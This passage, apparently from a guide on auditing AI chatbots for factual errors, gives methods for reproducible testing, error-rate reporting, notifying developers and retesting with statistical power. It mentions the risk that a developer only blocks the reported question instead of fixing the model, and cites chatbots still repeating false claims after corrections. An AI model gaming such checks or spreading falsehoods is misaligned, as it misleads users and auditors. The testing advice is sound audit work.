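- Record the exact prompt, the full answer, the date, the product and its settings, so that others can try to reproduce the error. The same question can produce different answers, so the critic should ask it several times.
- Publish a rate as well as an example. The rate should come from questions chosen before seeing the answers, with correct, wrong and declined answers counted separately.
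- Notify the developer before publishing, as the auditors in *Actionable Auditing* did. This gives it a chance to point out mistakes in the test.
- Ask whether the developer changed the model's training, its release tests, its instructions or sources, or only blocked the reported question.
- Retest after a week and again when the next model comes out, using new wordings that the developer has not seen. Rivals should get the same questions.

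Testers should not assume that publishing a correction solves the problem. In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots gave false information about claims circulating online both before and after it had written about them. The retest should be large enough to detect a real improvement. If a product's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, asking about 200 questions in each round gives an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.
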